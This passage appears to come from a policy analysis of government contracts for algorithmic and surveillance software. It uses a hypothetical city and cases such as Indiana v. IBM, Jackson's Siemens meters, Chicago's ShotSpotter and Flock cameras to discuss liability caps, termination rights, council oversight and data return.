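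In *escrow*, an independent company stores a copy of the vendor's code and releases it under agreed conditions. It is often set up in case the vendor goes bankrupt, but it can also help with audits. If Marlow's vendor updates its program every month, an expert examining a decision from last March needs the version that was running then. A stored copy helps only if it includes everything needed to run that version, and somebody should occasionally check that it does.

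Independent testing requires the least disclosure from the vendor, because the tester submits made-up cases and real ones with known answers without seeing the code. But testing cannot cover every case. SIS-A requires three ratings from 0 to 4 on each of 49 items, so there are up to 5¹⁴⁷ possible answer sheets, a number with 103 digits. A tester who knows the written rules can concentrate on cases where errors are most likely, such as a person just below the cutoff for more help. This would require the vendor to share the manual with the tester, but not the code.

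## Who pays when the system does harm

Suppose a test shows that a faulty update wrongly froze 900 rent-assistance payments in the city of Marlow. The city has spent $250,000 on overtime to release them, and landlords have evicted some of the tenants who were waiting. The contract may entitle the city to recover its $250,000 from the vendor. It probably gives the tenants nothing, because they did not sign it and such contracts commonly allow only the parties to enforce them. To get any money, the tenants need a law that lets them sue the city or the vendor.

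### What the vendor owes the city

Several clauses together determine how much of the city's loss the vendor has to cover.

| Clause | What it does | What it could mean for Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Promises that the product will meet a standard | If the vendor promised to follow the city's written rules, the faulty update is a breach |
| Service-level credit | Cuts the fee when the vendor misses a target | 10% off a monthly fee of $50,000, or $5,000 |
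| Indemnity | Covers losses from specified claims | The vendor may have to pay if tenants sue the city |
| Liability cap | Sets the most the vendor can owe | One year's fees, or $600,000 |
| Exclusion | Removes a type of loss altogether | The vendor may owe nothing for *consequential* losses, the knock-on costs of a failure |

An indemnity protects the customer only against the claims it lists. Vendors often accept one for copyright infringement or data breaches. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises customers to ask for cover against biased or inaccurate outputs too, but warns that a vendor may refuse. It also recommends keeping indemnities outside the liability cap, or giving them a *supercap*, a higher limit for particular kinds of harm.

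Suppose the evicted tenants sue Marlow and settle for $1.5 million. If the vendor breached its warranty but the contract excludes consequential losses, the shares that Marlow and the vendor each pay could vary widely.

| Indemnity | Vendor pays | City pays |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only copyright and data-breach claims | $250,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Covers wrong decisions, within the $600,000 cap | $600,000 | $1,150,000 |
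| Covers wrong decisions, with a separate supercap of $1.8 million | $1,750,000 | $0 |

These clauses can also affect whether officials overrule the software. If a caseworker has the final say, the vendor can argue that she caused the harm by approving a bad result. National Law Review therefore suggests that the order form state how human review affects the vendor's liability.

Let *q* be the chance that a score is wrong, given what the caseworker knows, and let *s* be the share of the cost that the vendor covers if she follows a wrong score. Suppose the vendor covers nothing if she wrongly overrides a correct one, and that both mistakes cost the same. Overriding makes a mistake less likely whenever *q* is above 50%, but it saves the city money only when

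*1 − q < (1 − s)q*.

Suppose that following a wrong score and overriding a correct one cause equally costly harm, and that the vendor covers 80% of the cost only when the caseworker follows the score. Overriding then lowers the city's expected cost only if the chance that the score is wrong exceeds 83%. A caseworker who is 70% sure that a score is wrong should override it, but the city's lawyers would have a financial reason to tell her not to.

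If the vendor pays for the software's mistakes but not for mistaken overrides, Marlow's benefits office has a budget reason to prefer the software's mistakes to its own. Making the vendor pay for honest override mistakes too would remove this incentive, but a vendor can fairly object to insuring decisions it did not make. Ending the vendor's liability whenever an official approves a score would also remove the incentive, but it would give the vendor less reason to fix the program. Marlow could instead pay all claims from a central fund and put any money from the vendor into the same fund, so that neither kind of mistake would affect the office's budget.

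### Indiana v. IBM

Indiana and IBM spent nine years in court over clauses like these. On December 27, 2006, they signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernize what Governor Mitch Daniels called "America's worst welfare system". Applicants, who had previously met with caseworkers at county offices, would be able to apply online or by phone, and workers at central service centers would process their scanned documents. IBM led a group of subcontractors, while the state kept control of policy.

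Problems appeared as soon as the system reached its first 12 counties, but the state extended it to 59 of Indiana's 92 counties and expanded IBM's job 11 times. Then a recession and floods increased the number of applicants. In March 2009 the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits, misfiled scans and late decisions. Federal regulators later passed on complaints that people had wrongly lost benefits or had not heard about their right to appeal.

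That October the state announced that it was ending the contract for cause. It had paid IBM about $437 million. On May 13, 2010, the state sued IBM for more than $170 million, and IBM sued the state for more than $52 million.

The case depended on whether IBM's breach was *material*, meaning serious enough to justify ending the contract for cause. The state could have ended the contract without giving a reason, but then it could not have recovered the cost of replacing IBM.

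| Date | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Trial judge finds no material breach | The state owes IBM $52 million |
| February 2014 | Appeals court finds a material breach | IBM keeps $49.5 million of its award but owes damages |
| March 2016 | Indiana Supreme Court agrees, for different reasons | The case returns to the trial judge to set the damages |
| May 2016 | Trial judge finds that the state proved no damages | The Supreme Court cancels this ruling and orders a new judge |
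| 2017 | New judge awards the state $128 million | IBM owes $78.2 million after subtracting the state's debts |
| June 2019 | Supreme Court upholds the award | IBM still owes $78.2 million |

The first trial judge wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case," according to Law360 (2012). He blamed both misguided government policy and corporate ambition.

The state nearly lost its case because of the contract's performance measures. The accuracy targets applied only once the new system was running in every county, which never happened, so the state could not cite a missed accuracy target when IBM's system mishandled a claim. IBM missed deadlines for processing applications, but it paid *liquidated damages* for them, amounts the contract had fixed in advance. The trial judge treated these payments as an acceptable substitute for meeting the deadlines. IBM also argued that many of the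 36 complaints were unrelated to any measure in the contract. In October 2008, a state official had rated IBM mostly 9s and 10s out of 10 in a satisfaction survey.

Other terms of the same contract helped the state win. Justice David (2016), in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, noted that paying liquidated damages did not limit the state's right to terminate. One of the eight measures of IBM's work was the state's satisfaction, and IBM executives admitted that the state had good reason to be dissatisfied in 2009. Another clause allowed a series of smaller breaches to count together as a material breach. The court found no single breach serious enough, so the state might well have lost without that clause.

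IBM could not blame the recession or the floods because it had not followed the contract's procedures for either. It should have requested a change order for the recession and given formal notice about the floods.

The size of the award depended on how the judges classified the state's losses. The contract limited IBM's liability to $125 million for direct damages, including the cost of replacing its services, but only $3 million for consequential damages. After dropping IBM, the state built a "hybrid" system that moved eligibility decisions back to local offices. More than $103 million of the damages came from higher payments to subcontractors under that system.

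IBM argued that it should not have to pay for a different and more expensive system. The Indiana Court of Appeals disagreed, calling the two systems essentially the same because IBM had promised from the start that people could still get help face to face. The Supreme Court let that conclusion stand. Justice Geoffrey Slaughter dissented in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019), noting that the state had first tried to buy the hybrid system from IBM through a change order, which would have made little sense if the contract already covered it.

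I think Slaughter's reading of the change order is better, though IBM's promise of local help weakens his claim that the hybrid was a different product. If his view had prevailed, the $3 million limit would have applied to most of the state's losses, and the state could have owed IBM as much as $47 million.

The state also argued for a higher cap on direct damages. The contract capped them at $125 million or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was greater. The state measured the 12 months back from its notice in October 2009, which gave $158 million in fees. The judges measured back from the state's first demand for money, the lawsuit it filed seven months later, so the $125 million cap applied. That ruling alone made little difference because the direct losses the judges accepted were only slightly over $125 million. But the judges also rejected a claim for $36.5 million in new staff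 salaries. If the state had won on both points, it could have received up to $33 million more.

The court subtracted about $49.8 million from the $128 million award for what the state owed IBM, mainly for taking over IBM's subcontracts and keeping its equipment. The dispute over interest continued until a rehearing opinion in October 2019, according to Case Clips (2019). By then the lawsuit had lasted about three times as long as IBM's work on the project. The damages reimbursed the state for its own costs, and none of the money was for the applicants.

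### Jackson's water meters

Siemens agreed to pay Jackson, Mississippi, almost the full price of a failed water-metering contract, and did so far faster than IBM paid Indiana. The city had hired Siemens in 2012, for about $90 million, to install new water meters and a billing system and to repair its water and sewer works. About $65 million of that was for the meters and computer systems, or roughly $1,000 for each of the 64,998 meters, according to the Jackson Free Press.

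The new system was supposed to pay for itself. The city alleged in its complaint that Siemens had guaranteed $120 million in savings. Instead, some customers got bills that were too high or too low, and others got no bills for long periods. Northside Sun's *Siemens suit moving forward* reported that about 35,500 of the meters were faulty, which is more than half of those the city had ordered.

Jackson sued Siemens in June 2019 for $225 million and doubled its claim in November, according to the Associated Press (2020). The city alleged that Siemens and its subcontractors had committed fraud, partly by reselling meters to one another to raise the price. The mayor said this had pushed the cost from about $45 million to nearly $90 million (City of Jackson, *Mayor Lumumba Announces Settlement in Siemens Case*). Siemens settled in February 2020, so no court decided whether the allegations were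 true.

Fraud is a useful claim for a government whose contract has a low liability cap, because courts are often unwilling to enforce a cap against a fraud claim. But fraud is harder to prove than a breach of contract. The speed and size of the settlement suggest that Siemens took the claim seriously, though a company may also pay to avoid a long trial and bad publicity.

The Jackson Free Press put the Siemens settlement at $89.8 million, about a fifth of the city's final demand. In *Lightfoot Secures Significant Settlement for City of Jackson in Siemens Lawsuit* (2020), the city's lawyers, Lightfoot, Franklin & White, reported net proceeds of $59.8 million, so about a third of the settlement never reached the city. The city then had to repay a $7 million emergency water loan, which left just under $53 million, according to the Northside Sun. The city also kept $25 million in improvements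 to its wastewater system.

The money did not repair the billing system. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that another company was replacing the Siemens meters. The mayor said the billing errors had wiped out the fund that paid for street paving and sewer repairs. In the summer of 2022, the city's main water treatment plant failed, leaving about 150,000 people without safe running water. Decades of neglect and a flood contributed to that failure, but a utility that can't bill its customers also has less money for repairs.

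In July 2019 an after-school club and others filed a proposed class action against Siemens on behalf of people who paid for water, according to Shaak's *Siemens Industry Sued Over Alleged Water Utility System Failures in Jackson, MS*. They needed a separate suit because a settlement with the city repays the city and does not automatically refund households for inflated bills.

### When the public can sue the vendor

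Section 1983, a federal law, lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting with a state's authority. It usually doesn't cover private companies, but a court may treat a company as a *state actor* if, for example, the company worked closely enough with officials on the decision that caused the harm.

People accused by Michigan's fraud-detection program used this law in *Cahoo v. SAS* to sue state officials and the companies that had worked on the program. According to a later summary by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the district judge allowed constitutional claims against two of the companies, FAST and CSG, to proceed at an early stage. The ruling treated the companies as possible state actors. The standard was low because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

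The best-known ruling in the case is the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). It is weaker precedent against vendors than its title suggests, because it was state officials who appealed, claiming immunity for themselves. The court allowed the due process claim against them to continue. SAS was no longer a defendant when the district judge considered whether the case should go to trial. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the two remaining officials were immune. In its published rulings, the court never ordered FAST or CSG to pay anyone.

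Suing a vendor matters most when the government is protected from damages claims. A state can't be sued for damages under Section 1983, and its officials have qualified immunity unless they violated a clearly established right. That can leave the company as the only defendant able to pay. Michigan's claimants did better against the agency than against vendors, but the $20 million class settlement came only after the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages under the Michigan constitution.

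Vendors sometimes share government officials' qualified immunity. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court denied it to guards at a privately run prison, partly because competition gave their employer a reason to do the job well. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court granted it to a private lawyer whom a city had hired for an investigation. A software company resembles the prison firm more than the lawyer, but neither case decides whether software vendors have immunity.

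Another defense protects contractors that follow the government's instructions. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter copilot who drowned after a crash at sea. His father blamed an escape hatch that opened outward, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. A contractor that ignores its instructions gets less protection. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Court refused immunity to a marketing firm accused of violating the Navy's instructions by sending recruiting texts to people who had not agreed to receive them.

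These are federal contractor cases, and state law may treat a city's supplier differently. But by their reasoning, the more control a government such as Marlow has over the rules in its program, the more easily the vendor can argue that it merely followed instructions. FAST could make that argument because Michigan's agency controlled the questions that led to a finding of fraud. Marlow could reduce the problem by requiring the vendor to warn it in writing when a requested rule is likely to harm people. A vendor that gave no warning would then find it harder to blame the city.

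In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue software makers. It applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, and covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the maker refuses. A contract cannot limit what the maker owes the injured person, so a liability cap in a city's contract would not apply to that person's claim.

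The directive helps much less with wrong benefit decisions. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and neither discrimination nor a breach of privacy is enough by itself. Someone injured when faulty software disables a bus's brakes could have a claim, but someone whose rent assistance stops couldn't claim the missing money. A person who became clinically depressed after a false fraud accusation might try to claim, but would have to persuade a court that a benefits program's mistake was a safety defect. The city couldn't recover its own losses under the directive either, because only individuals can claim.

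### The 25% cap on removal costs

Replacing a failed system can cost a government more than the vendor has promised to pay. After a termination for cause, the final AI contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) limits what a vendor owes for *decommissioning* (removing its system) to 25% of the affected order, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

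Suppose an agency ends a $2 million order for cause and spends $1.2 million moving its data, retraining staff and removing the old system. The vendor owes at most 25% of the order's value, or $500,000, so the government pays at least the remaining $700,000.

| Value of the order | Removal cost | Most the vendor owes | Left for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $0 |
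| $2 million | $1.2 million | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| $1 | $1.2 million | 25 cents | almost $1.2 million |

The last row is extreme but plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic have offered their tools to federal agencies for $1. If the clause applied to an order at that price, the vendor's promise to pay for removal would be nearly worthless. A vendor can set a very low price to attract an agency, but the cost of removing the tool depends on how many people and systems rely on it. GSA could address this by setting the cap at the greater of 25% and a fixed sum, as Indiana's contract with IBM did for direct damages.

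The cap has a reasonable purpose. A vendor cannot know in advance how deeply an agency will build a tool into its work, and the agency has more control over that. Having to pay part of the removal cost gives the agency a reason to keep the tool easy to remove. But if the tool becomes hard to remove anyway, having to pay the remaining $700,000 gives the agency a reason to keep a bad system.

GSA's terms became more favorable to vendors during drafting. An earlier draft made a contractor liable for reasonable decommissioning costs if the government ended the contract over its "Unbiased AI Principles", according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised draft in June added a cap and required notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause.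 The final clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so a vendor should not be able to lower the 25% cap through terms on its website.

### Do higher caps buy safer systems?

Supporters of higher liability caps argue that a vendor will test more carefully if it has to pay for failures. Vendors reply that they will charge more for the added risk or stop bidding, and both arguments can hold for the same contract.

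Suppose Marlow's program has a 10% chance of a failure that costs $5 million, and $100,000 of extra testing would reduce the chance to 4%. The testing is worth buying because it reduces the expected loss by $300,000. But the vendor counts only the losses it would have to pay. If its liability is capped at *C*, the testing saves it an expected 0.06*C*, so it will test only if the cap is above about $1.67 million.

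| Liability cap | Does the vendor test? | Vendor's expected cost | City's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| $2 million | Yes | $180,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |
| $5 million | Yes | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |

Even if the vendor passes its whole cost on to the city, raising the cap from $1 million to $2 million adds $80,000 to the price and saves the city $280,000. Raising it again to $5 million adds no safety and only moves the remaining risk to the vendor, which may charge extra for carrying it. A large city can probably bear that risk more cheaply than a small software company.

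The table assumes that the vendor always pays up to the cap after a failure. If lawsuits are so slow and uncertain that the city collects only half the time, the cap has to exceed $3.3 million before the vendor will test. Indiana's nine years in court suggest this is a realistic worry. Clear measures of failure can therefore improve safety as much as a higher cap, with little added expense for an honest vendor.

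Little evidence shows that higher caps drive bidders away. In his dissent, Slaughter predicted that vendors would avoid Indiana or charge it a risk premium, but he was concerned about paying for work beyond the contract, and he gave no figures. The Alliance for Digital Innovation said parts of GSA's clause could keep technology companies out of public contracts (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*), but this is a forecast from an industry group with an interest in lighter terms. The evidence for higher caps is no better, since IBM's potential liability of $125 million did not prevent the failure in Indiana.

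Marlow could test the reply about prices by asking each bidder in its tender to quote for two liability caps, such as $1 million and $2 million. If the higher cap added $80,000 to the price, it would probably be worth buying. If every bidder added $500,000 or refused to quote, the city would learn either that the higher cap was too expensive or that the vendors thought a failure was much more likely than they had admitted.

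A high cap also gives the city little protection if the vendor cannot pay. A company with $300,000 in the bank might accept a $5 million cap because it would go bankrupt long before reaching it. National Law Review recommends requiring insurance with appropriate limits and naming the customer as an additional insured. Marlow should check that the policy covers wrong decisions as well as data breaches, because otherwise the city would have to rely on the vendor's own money to cover harm from those decisions.

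## Which public body can renew or end the contract

On February 23, 2012, Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed the agreement that gave New Orleans free use of Palantir's predictive policing software. Police analysts used it to trace links between shooting victims, suspects and people officers had stopped and questioned. They drew up a list of about 3,900 people they considered at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. The city extended the agreement three times. In early 2018, reporters showed documents about the program to the city council's president and the head of its criminal justice committee, and neither had heard of it, according to Type Investigations (2018). Two weeks after the story appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement.

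The software was a gift, so it bypassed the usual purchasing checks, as Johnson and colleagues point out, but the city's form of government also mattered. New Orleans has a "strong mayor" government, in which the council does not approve police contracts or policies. If the city had paid for the software, a council member might have noticed it in the budget, but the council still would have had no vote on it. The program was not strictly secret, since a writer for the ACLU, the civil liberties group, had heard a presentation about it at a conference on big data.

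New Orleans paid no money for Palantir's crime-forecasting software, but Palantir got access to city data to train it. The company also used the New Orleans program to market its services to another law enforcement agency for a multimillion-dollar contract.

### Who counts as "the City"

Suppose Marlow's contract lets "the City" end it on 30 days' notice without showing that the vendor did anything wrong, which lawyers call *termination for convenience*. This is a strong right, but if the contract says that the benefits director exercises it, the council cannot use it to end a program the director likes. A clause letting the director extend the contract for five years would be good for the benefits office but could be bad for voters, because one unelected official could commit the city past the next election.

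The mayor often signs large contracts, while the council passes the budget and ordinances. An auditor can investigate and publish findings but usually can't cancel a contract. A court can void one, but only after somebody sues. If the mayor and council disagree, the result depends on what the rules require when the contract expires.

| Rule at expiry | Mayor wants to keep the software, council wants to drop it | Mayor wants to drop it, council wants to keep it |
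|---|---|---|
| The mayor alone can renew | It stays | It goes |
| Renewal needs both | It goes | It goes |
| The contract renews unless both agree to end it | It stays | It stays |

The second rule suits software that can stop someone's rent money or send police to their door, because both elected branches have to keep supporting the software. But a political quarrel can shut down a system the city cannot replace. Chicago and Denver both followed the first rule, with opposite results.

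### ShotSpotter in Chicago

ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect gunfire and alert the police. In 2018, Chicago signed a contract based on Louisville's with the company, now called SoundThinking. It covered 117.5 square miles, mostly on the South and West Sides, at $65,000 per square mile a year, or about $7.6 million annually. When Brandon Johnson ran for mayor in 2023, he promised to end the contract. But that June, his administration carried out a $10.2 million extension that his predecessor had agreed to, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Taxpayers to Spend an Additional $4.2M* (2024).

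On February 13, 2024, three days before the city's ShotSpotter contract expired, the mayor announced that the city would stop using the system on September 22. This committed the city to seven more months of service, covering the summer and the Democratic National Convention. The city and the vendor reached a deal hours before the system was due to be shut off.

The city agreed to pay $8.6 million for a nine-month extension, including a two-month transition after the shutdown. WTTW News reported that the price per square mile rose 13%, to $73,500. That understates the increase, because the new price apparently covered only nine months, while the old one covered a year. Multiplying $73,500 by 117.5 square miles gives $8.6 million, the full price of the extension. The monthly cost therefore rose by about 50%, from $636,000 to $960,000.

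In September SoundThinking offered to cut its fee by 48%. Axios' *Alders vote to give police chief ShotSpotter power* (2024) put the fee at $1.2 million a month, which is consistent with the $8.6 million if that total covers only the seven months before the shutdown. The discount would have lowered the fee to $624,000 a month, about what Chicago had paid under the original contract. A clause letting the city extend the contract for up to a year at the old price would have saved it about $2.9 million over the nine months.

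City officials said the mayor could extend the ShotSpotter contract without a council vote or competing bids, but many council members wanted a say in ending it. Alderman David Moore first proposed letting each member decide whether to keep ShotSpotter in their own ward, WBEZ (2024) reported. In May the council passed his measure requiring a full council vote before the mayor could remove the system from a ward that wanted it. South Side Weekly reports the vote as 34–14, and FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago City Council votes to keep ShotSpotter in major defeat for Johnson* as 34–16. The mayor said the measure "did nothing" because the council had no executive authority.

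On September 18 the council tried another approach, voting 33–14 to let the police superintendent, Larry Snelling, sign a new contract himself. The mayor announced a veto about an hour later, and the alerts stopped that Sunday. Overriding the veto would have taken 34 votes, one more than the ordinance had received.

The mayor probably had the better legal argument. His corporation counsel said the council was taking over a power reserved to the executive. Dick Simpson, a political scientist and former alderman, told South Side Weekly that Chicago's mayors have generally been free to make contracts as long as the money is in the budget, though very large contracts sometimes need council approval. No court had time to rule on the question before the shutdown.

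The ordinance also had a practical weakness, because a council can block a contract by refusing to fund it but needs someone else to sign a new one. Even with a 34th vote, the council would have had to rely on Snelling, the police chief, to defy the mayor who appointed him. Snelling supported ShotSpotter but declined to say what he thought of the contract.

### What the ShotSpotter evidence measured

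Chicago's inspector general found that fewer than one in ten ShotSpotter alerts led to evidence of a gun crime. A February 2024 report by the county prosecutor found that 1% of alerts led to an arrest. These figures suggest that ShotSpotter rarely helps police catch anyone. They don't show that nine in ten alerts were false, because someone can fire a gun and leave before officers arrive. In 2023 police also reported to the company hundreds of shootings that the system had missed, including one in which somebody fired 55 rounds and two men were critically wounded.

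Supporters cited response times, although a faster police response does not prove that more victims survive. Police said ShotSpotter was often the first or only alert they received about a shooting, according to Axios' *Chicago alders vote for greater voice on safety tech* (2024). Alderwoman Pat Dowell argued that the system was for detecting gunshots, not reducing violence. Her colleague Andre Vasquez replied that the company had originally promised less violence and more convictions. Both could be right, since the system could still be useful for detecting gunshots even if it failed to deliver what the company promised.

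The shutdown allowed a better test. Chicago could compare how quickly ambulances reached shooting victims before and after September 22, in districts that lost the microphones and in districts that never had them. If the difference between the two groups didn't change, the supporters' best argument would be much weaker.

Both sides could also claim to speak for voters. The mayor had won a citywide election after promising to end the contract. According to the Chicago Crusader's *Black Aldermen vote to help Chicago keep ShotSpotter*, one alderman said that 72% of residents polled in his ward wanted ShotSpotter or something like it, and 14 of the 18 Black aldermen voted for the September ordinance. This support makes it harder to treat the dispute as one between police and the neighborhoods they patrol.

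### Denver's $500,000 threshold

Denver Mayor Mike Johnston wanted to keep the city's license plate cameras, but the city council had doubts about them. The city installed 111 cameras from Flock Safety in 2024 for an eight-month pilot. In May 2025 the council unanimously rejected a two-year extension, but Government Technology reported that Johnston's office had itself asked for the rejection by then, after an intense backlash.

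Denver's city council must approve any city contract over $500,000. That summer, the mayor's office approved a new contract with Flock for just under that amount, without a council vote. In October it extended the contract by five months, through March 2026, at no cost and again without a vote. In The Denver Gazette's *Denver mayor extends Flock contract despite privacy concerns* (2025), Councilwoman Sarah Parady objected to "another unilateral extension of this mass surveillance contract." She also said the city's surveillance task force learned of the terms from the media.

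The mayor got better terms from Flock, which agreed to give access only to Denver's police, block searches related to immigration or reproductive health care, and pay $100,000 for any improper release of data, CBS News reported. The mayor also promised to bring any long-term contract to the council. One council member who supported license plate readers said they helped make up for a shortage of officers in her district. In April 2026, Denver decided to replace Flock with Axon, another police technology company, under a one-year contract, according to Hoodline (2026).

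The two smaller deals kept the cameras running for about ten months after the council's rejection. A price at or near the threshold does not prove that officials meant to avoid a vote, and a city may have good reasons for a short extension while it looks for another supplier. But a threshold that applies to each contract separately makes a vote easy to avoid. Suppose Marlow's council must approve anything over $100,000, and its scoring program costs $50,000 a month. The benefits director could keep the program running indefinitely on seven-week extensions, each costing about $80,000.

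Marlow could close this gap by adding up everything it has spent on the same system over three years, including renewals. It should count free months at the normal price. Otherwise a vendor could avoid the council by charging nothing, as Palantir did in New Orleans and Flock did for five months in Denver.

### Purchases the council never sees

A threshold doesn't help if the council cannot see the purchase. New York's comptroller kept the police department's Palantir contract off the public record for security reasons, and nobody brought it to the city council for approval. Type Investigations reported that Palantir's work for the Los Angeles police went through a private police foundation. Hiding a supplier's name and price from the council that pays the bill is much harder to justify than hiding the location of a detective's camera, especially if a few members could read the contract in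 private.

Some public bodies also sign their own contracts. New York City's public hospital corporation paid Palantir almost $4 million from 2023 for software that helped it bill Medicaid and other programs, partly by scanning patients' health notes. After a news report and protests in early 2026, the city council heard in testimony that the deal was ending, according to The Intercept (2026). A council can question a contract in public even if it doesn't approve it, as long as it knows the contract exists.

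### What surveillance ordinances require

Some cities require a council vote on surveillance technology regardless of price. Their laws often follow Community Control Over Police Surveillance, a model the ACLU promotes. Before acquiring a tool, an agency must typically publish a description of it and a policy for its use, hold a public hearing and get the council's approval. The agency must then report each year on how it uses the tool. The ACLU argues that under such a law, New Orleans could not have used Palantir's software before residents knew about it. The occasional public mentions of the program support this argument, because a council member may miss a mention at a big data conference but will probably notice an item that needs a vote.

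Weaker laws require disclosure without letting the council decide whether a tool is used. New York's POST Act of 2020 makes the police publish a policy for each surveillance tool but doesn't give the council power to reject the tool. San Francisco passed a stronger law in 2019 that required its supervisors to approve surveillance technology, but in March 2024 voters loosened it so that police could use a new technology for a year before submitting a policy for it.

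It is hard to tell how well these ordinances work. If a council approves nearly everything, it may be rubber-stamping requests, or police may be proposing only tools they can defend. An ordinance may also keep a bad purchase from being proposed, which leaves no vote to count. Even after a council approves a system like Flock's, its settings can allow searches that the city's policy forbids.

Another weakness is that a surveillance law would cover a license plate reader but probably not Marlow's rent-assistance program, which can do more harm to a family. If Marlow wants a vote on tools like that, its ordinance should cover software that affects people's benefits, freedom or homes.

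### Do council votes slow useful tools?

Police and other departments reasonably complain that council votes take time and that council members know less about the work. If a review delays a program worth $40,000 a month by three months, the delay costs $120,000. If one proposal in 20 would do $1 million of harm and the review stops half of those, it prevents an average of $25,000 in harm per proposal, so the city would do better without it. For riskier tools, of which one in five would do $2 million of harm, the same review prevents an average of $200,000 and is worth the delay. This is a reason to limit votes to tools that could do serious harm, rather than to contracts above a certain price.

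An emergency exception can reduce the delay further by letting officials buy a tool for 90 days without a vote. The contract would then end automatically unless the council approved it. The exception should not be renewable, or Marlow would return to seven-week extensions.

The other complaint is that votes politicize operations, and Chicago offers some support for this. Moore's ward-by-ward plan could have left gaps in the microphone network in wards whose aldermen opposed it. South Side Weekly reported that a lobbyist who helped him write the May ordinance had given at least $450 to his campaign committee since the previous December. Moore denied that the money influenced him, and $450 is a small sum in a big-city campaign.

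The decision was political even when it was left to the mayor. Ending ShotSpotter was a campaign promise, and the extension covered a national party convention. Choosing who controls the contract therefore means choosing which politicians decide and whether they do so in public. Councils are well placed to decide whether a city should have a tool, what it is for and when the permission expires, but they should let the police decide which alerts to answer first.

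### Cameras that came back

Ending a contract does not always remove the equipment. Evanston, Illinois, turned off its 19 Flock cameras on August 26, 2025, and sent the company a termination notice. The City of Evanston's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025) cites a state audit and Flock's admission that it had not set up proper permissions for a pilot with federal users. The Chicago Tribune's *After Evanston fires Flock, it reinstalls license-plate reader, so Evanston covers them* reports that Flock took cameras down, then put them back up without the city's consent, and that the city covered them with plastic sheeting.

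The same thing happened elsewhere. Cambridge, Massachusetts, deactivated and removed its 16 Flock cameras in late October 2025. A month later, Flock technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge, following a work order that should have been canceled. The City of Cambridge (2025) called this a "material breach of our trust and the agreement" and terminated the contract. In Grass Valley, California, residents saw a crew replacing cameras that the police had already taken down. Flock blamed an automated maintenance system and said the city had removed the cameras before the company finished processing the cancellation, according to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*.

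The explanations in Cambridge and Grass Valley suggest poor administration rather than defiance. A maintenance system may record a camera that a city has taken down as broken and send someone to fix it. But residents who had fought to remove the cameras had little reason to assume an innocent mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 officials in Dayton, Ohio, put black trash bags over all 72 of their Flock cameras to reassure the public, even though the cameras were no longer operating.

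A termination notice should cancel every open work order, and the vendor should confirm the cancellation in writing. The city can also require a new permit for each device, so that an installer with an old work order has no permission to use the pole.

### Getting the data back, and deleting it

In 2017 the New York Police Department canceled its Palantir contract and prepared to move to Cobalt, a system it had developed with IBM. The department wanted both its original records and the analysis its staff had produced with Palantir's software, such as connections between people, cars and arrests. It said Palantir had not supplied the full analysis in a standard format that would work with Cobalt, according to BuzzFeed News' *There's A Fight Brewing Between The NYPD And Silicon Valley's Palantir*.

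BuzzFeed's unnamed sources said Palantir had delivered a file but would not provide a way to translate it, arguing that this would expose its intellectual property, according to Route Fifty's *NYPD struggles to move crime analysis from Palantir to home-grown system* (2017). The company denied withholding anything. A spokesperson said customers' data and analysis were always available "in an open and nonproprietary format," Complex (2017) reported.

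Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose a file contains the line "4471, 9082, 17". Any computer can open it, but it is useless unless someone explains that 4471 and 9082 are people and that 17 means they were in the same car. A contract that requires an "open format" may not require the vendor to provide that explanation. The contract should also name the analysis separately from the data, because a vendor can agree that the city owns its arrest records and still claim to own the method for linking them.

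Neither the public nor the city council had known that the NYPD was replacing Palantir's system, according to Just Security's *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD's Lack of Transparency*, so the council could hardly have asked for an exit plan.

Marlow should test an export in the contract's first year, while the vendor still hopes for a renewal. Someone who has never used the program could load the file into an ordinary database and try to reconstruct ten claims, including each score, the reasons for it and any override. If they can't, the city has several years to fix the problem.

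The vendor should delete its files only after the city has checked its own copy, because tenants may still be appealing the old program's decisions and their lawyers will need the records. Deleting the files may not undo what the vendor learned from them. Palantir used New Orleans data to train its forecasting software, and a promise to delete the data would not necessarily cover the trained software. The contract has to address training separately, preferably before the vendor receives any files.

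### Replacing meters people depend on

A South African court ended a city's metering contract long before the city could stop using the system. In 2013 the city of Tshwane, which includes Pretoria, began rolling out prepaid smart meters supplied and managed by PEU Capital Partners. Civic groups sued that December. In October 2017 the High Court declared the contract invalid and ordered the release of 950 million rand that the city had set aside to buy PEU's infrastructure. At the time the city was paying PEU and its subsidiary about 5 million rand a day, according to Engineering News' *Court declares contract between City of Tshwane, two service providers invalid*.

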